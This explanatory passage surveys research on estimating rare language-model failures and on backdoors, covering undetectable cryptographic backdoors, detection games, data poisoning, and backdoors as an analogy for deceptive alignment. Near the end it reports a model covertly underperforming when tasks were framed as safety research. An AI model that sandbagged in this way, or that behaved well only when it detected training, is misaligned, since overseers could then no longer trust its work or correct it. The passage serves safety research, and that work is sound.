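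Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often that activity would reach the level needed to produce the token. In the main version of activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton split each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

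To score the estimates, they used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Unlike log loss, this loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, however small p is.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate relies on finding examples. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training on its estimates could in principle reduce failures that no search has found.

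So far this is a proof of concept. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each output was a single token, but a dangerous plan might take thousands. The developer also has to specify a distribution of inputs broad enough to include the dangerous ones.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero, which could easily give a developer false reassurance. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts of an internal state can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous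 ones. The method requires a score for how close an input has come to causing the event. Uesato and colleagues rejected similar methods for their agents because a fall gives only a yes-or-no signal.

### Forecasting from milder failures

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from the queries in a small test that came closest to failing. A query that nearly always gets a safe answer may occasionally get a dangerous one, and repeated sampling can measure how often. They found that the highest probabilities of a dangerous answer in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows. If p is the probability for the worst 1 in n queries, −ln p falls by about the same factor each time n increases tenfold.

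Suppose the probability p of a dangerous answer is 0.1% for the worst 1 in 100 queries and 1% for the worst 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by one-third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by one-third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it drops to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst 1 in 100,000 queries would get a dangerous answer about 13% of the time. A developer could make this forecast from a test of 1,000 queries in which hardly any of the sampled answers were dangerous.

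Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

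The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the worst failures are extreme cases of milder ones. The fitted line depends on only the ten riskiest test queries, so an isolated failure would not affect the trend if every similar query got a safe answer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

An isolated failure of this kind can be deliberate. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular condition, called the trigger, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

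Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can make such a backdoor undetectable, in two senses:

- For any model, if the bank can only submit inputs and see the outputs, it cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.
- For some simple kinds of network, the bank cannot detect the backdoor even if it can inspect all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

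Both results depend on the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. The second relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for one kind of network and on finding a hidden pattern in a random graph for another. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but researchers have so far failed to find an efficient way to solve them, and breaking the backdoors would require one.

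Adversarial training cannot remove a backdoor of the first kind, because an adversary without the key would never find an example to train on. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers and check a proof that the company trained the model correctly. It could also add noise to each input before using the model, but this works only if the bank knows a limit on how much the trigger changes an input.

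### When defence is possible

A defender has an easier task if they only have to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs, then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

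If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of error is at most of order dε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of functions is. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, this bound is about one in a million, ignoring constants. For a network with billions of parameters, d can be in the billions or more, and the bound at the same ε is then too large to guarantee anything.

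To detect a backdoor, the defender trains new models on random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then compares their majority vote on the input in question with the suspect function's answer. If the trigger is rare enough, it almost never appears in these samples, so the new models do not learn the backdoor and their vote differs from the suspect function's answer on a triggered input. This rarity also keeps ordinary training from correcting the error.

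The answer changes when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which can represent any efficient computation. This is because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit, or rewrite it so that a defender who inspects it learns nothing useful beyond its outputs.

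A defender can detect some backdoors without using learning. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to it. Christiano and colleagues show that, when all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a backdoor in a reasonably small tree by checking whether the input goes through an unusually long series of tests. This takes no more time than running the tree once. They call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its output. They have few other examples, and none for large neural networks.

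*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on what an attacker can achieve by corrupting training data. If the rule that defines the trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples, a training procedure that installs the backdoor must learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

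In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be unlearnable. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which a developer worried about unsampled queries does not have.

### Whether ordinary training would hide errors this well

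Someone has to plant the cryptographic backdoors. An honest developer's random numbers contain no hidden secret, and ordinary training involves no secret key. Christiano and colleagues think their own obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues' results are therefore a serious concern for anyone who uses a model from an untrusted source, but they are weak evidence that honest training would produce an undetectable error.

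An error can be hard to find even without cryptography. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated informally, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks reach their answers. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are absent. The trigger would then come from how the model generalizes rather than from an attacker's choice, so proofs that assume a random trigger do not carry over.

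This weakens relearning the function as a defence. If ordinary training produced the deceptive behaviour once, similar training might produce it again in new models, which would then agree with the original. Christiano and colleagues consider mechanistic defences more promising, because a model that behaves differently outside training needs some internal process for telling the two situations apart. In principle, an inspector could look for that process directly. The developer also has the complete record of training, which defenders in the backdoor game lack.

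Some hidden errors may be easier to detect than others, because training can only build an ability by exercising it on sampled inputs. Carrying out a complicated harmful plan would require skills that the model had already used in training, so an inspector might find traces of them on ordinary inputs. This is an argument rather than a measured result. It doesn't help with simple misjudgements, such as misjudging an unfamiliar toxin, which require no special ability and could happen anywhere.

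In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor, or hidden trigger, once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. In one test with a harmless trait, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never showed the trait. A model trained on those examples plus a large amount of clean data showed it in 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger and in none of the responses to other prompts.

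Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data help the model associate the trait with the trigger instead of with the whole task. Diluting bad data can therefore strengthen its effect, and testing a dataset alone may not show its effect in a mixture. Reweighting also changes the mixture, so developers who reweight their data should test the new model, even if each part of the data passed its own test.

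Errors can also fall on inputs that are easy to sample but nobody has thought to compare. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reports that a model completed less of the work when matched tasks were framed as safety research. Comparing the groups revealed a difference that an average over all the tasks would have hidden. A developer who has identified such a group can apply group DRO or extra weight to the loss on its tasks, provided the grading detects the poor work.
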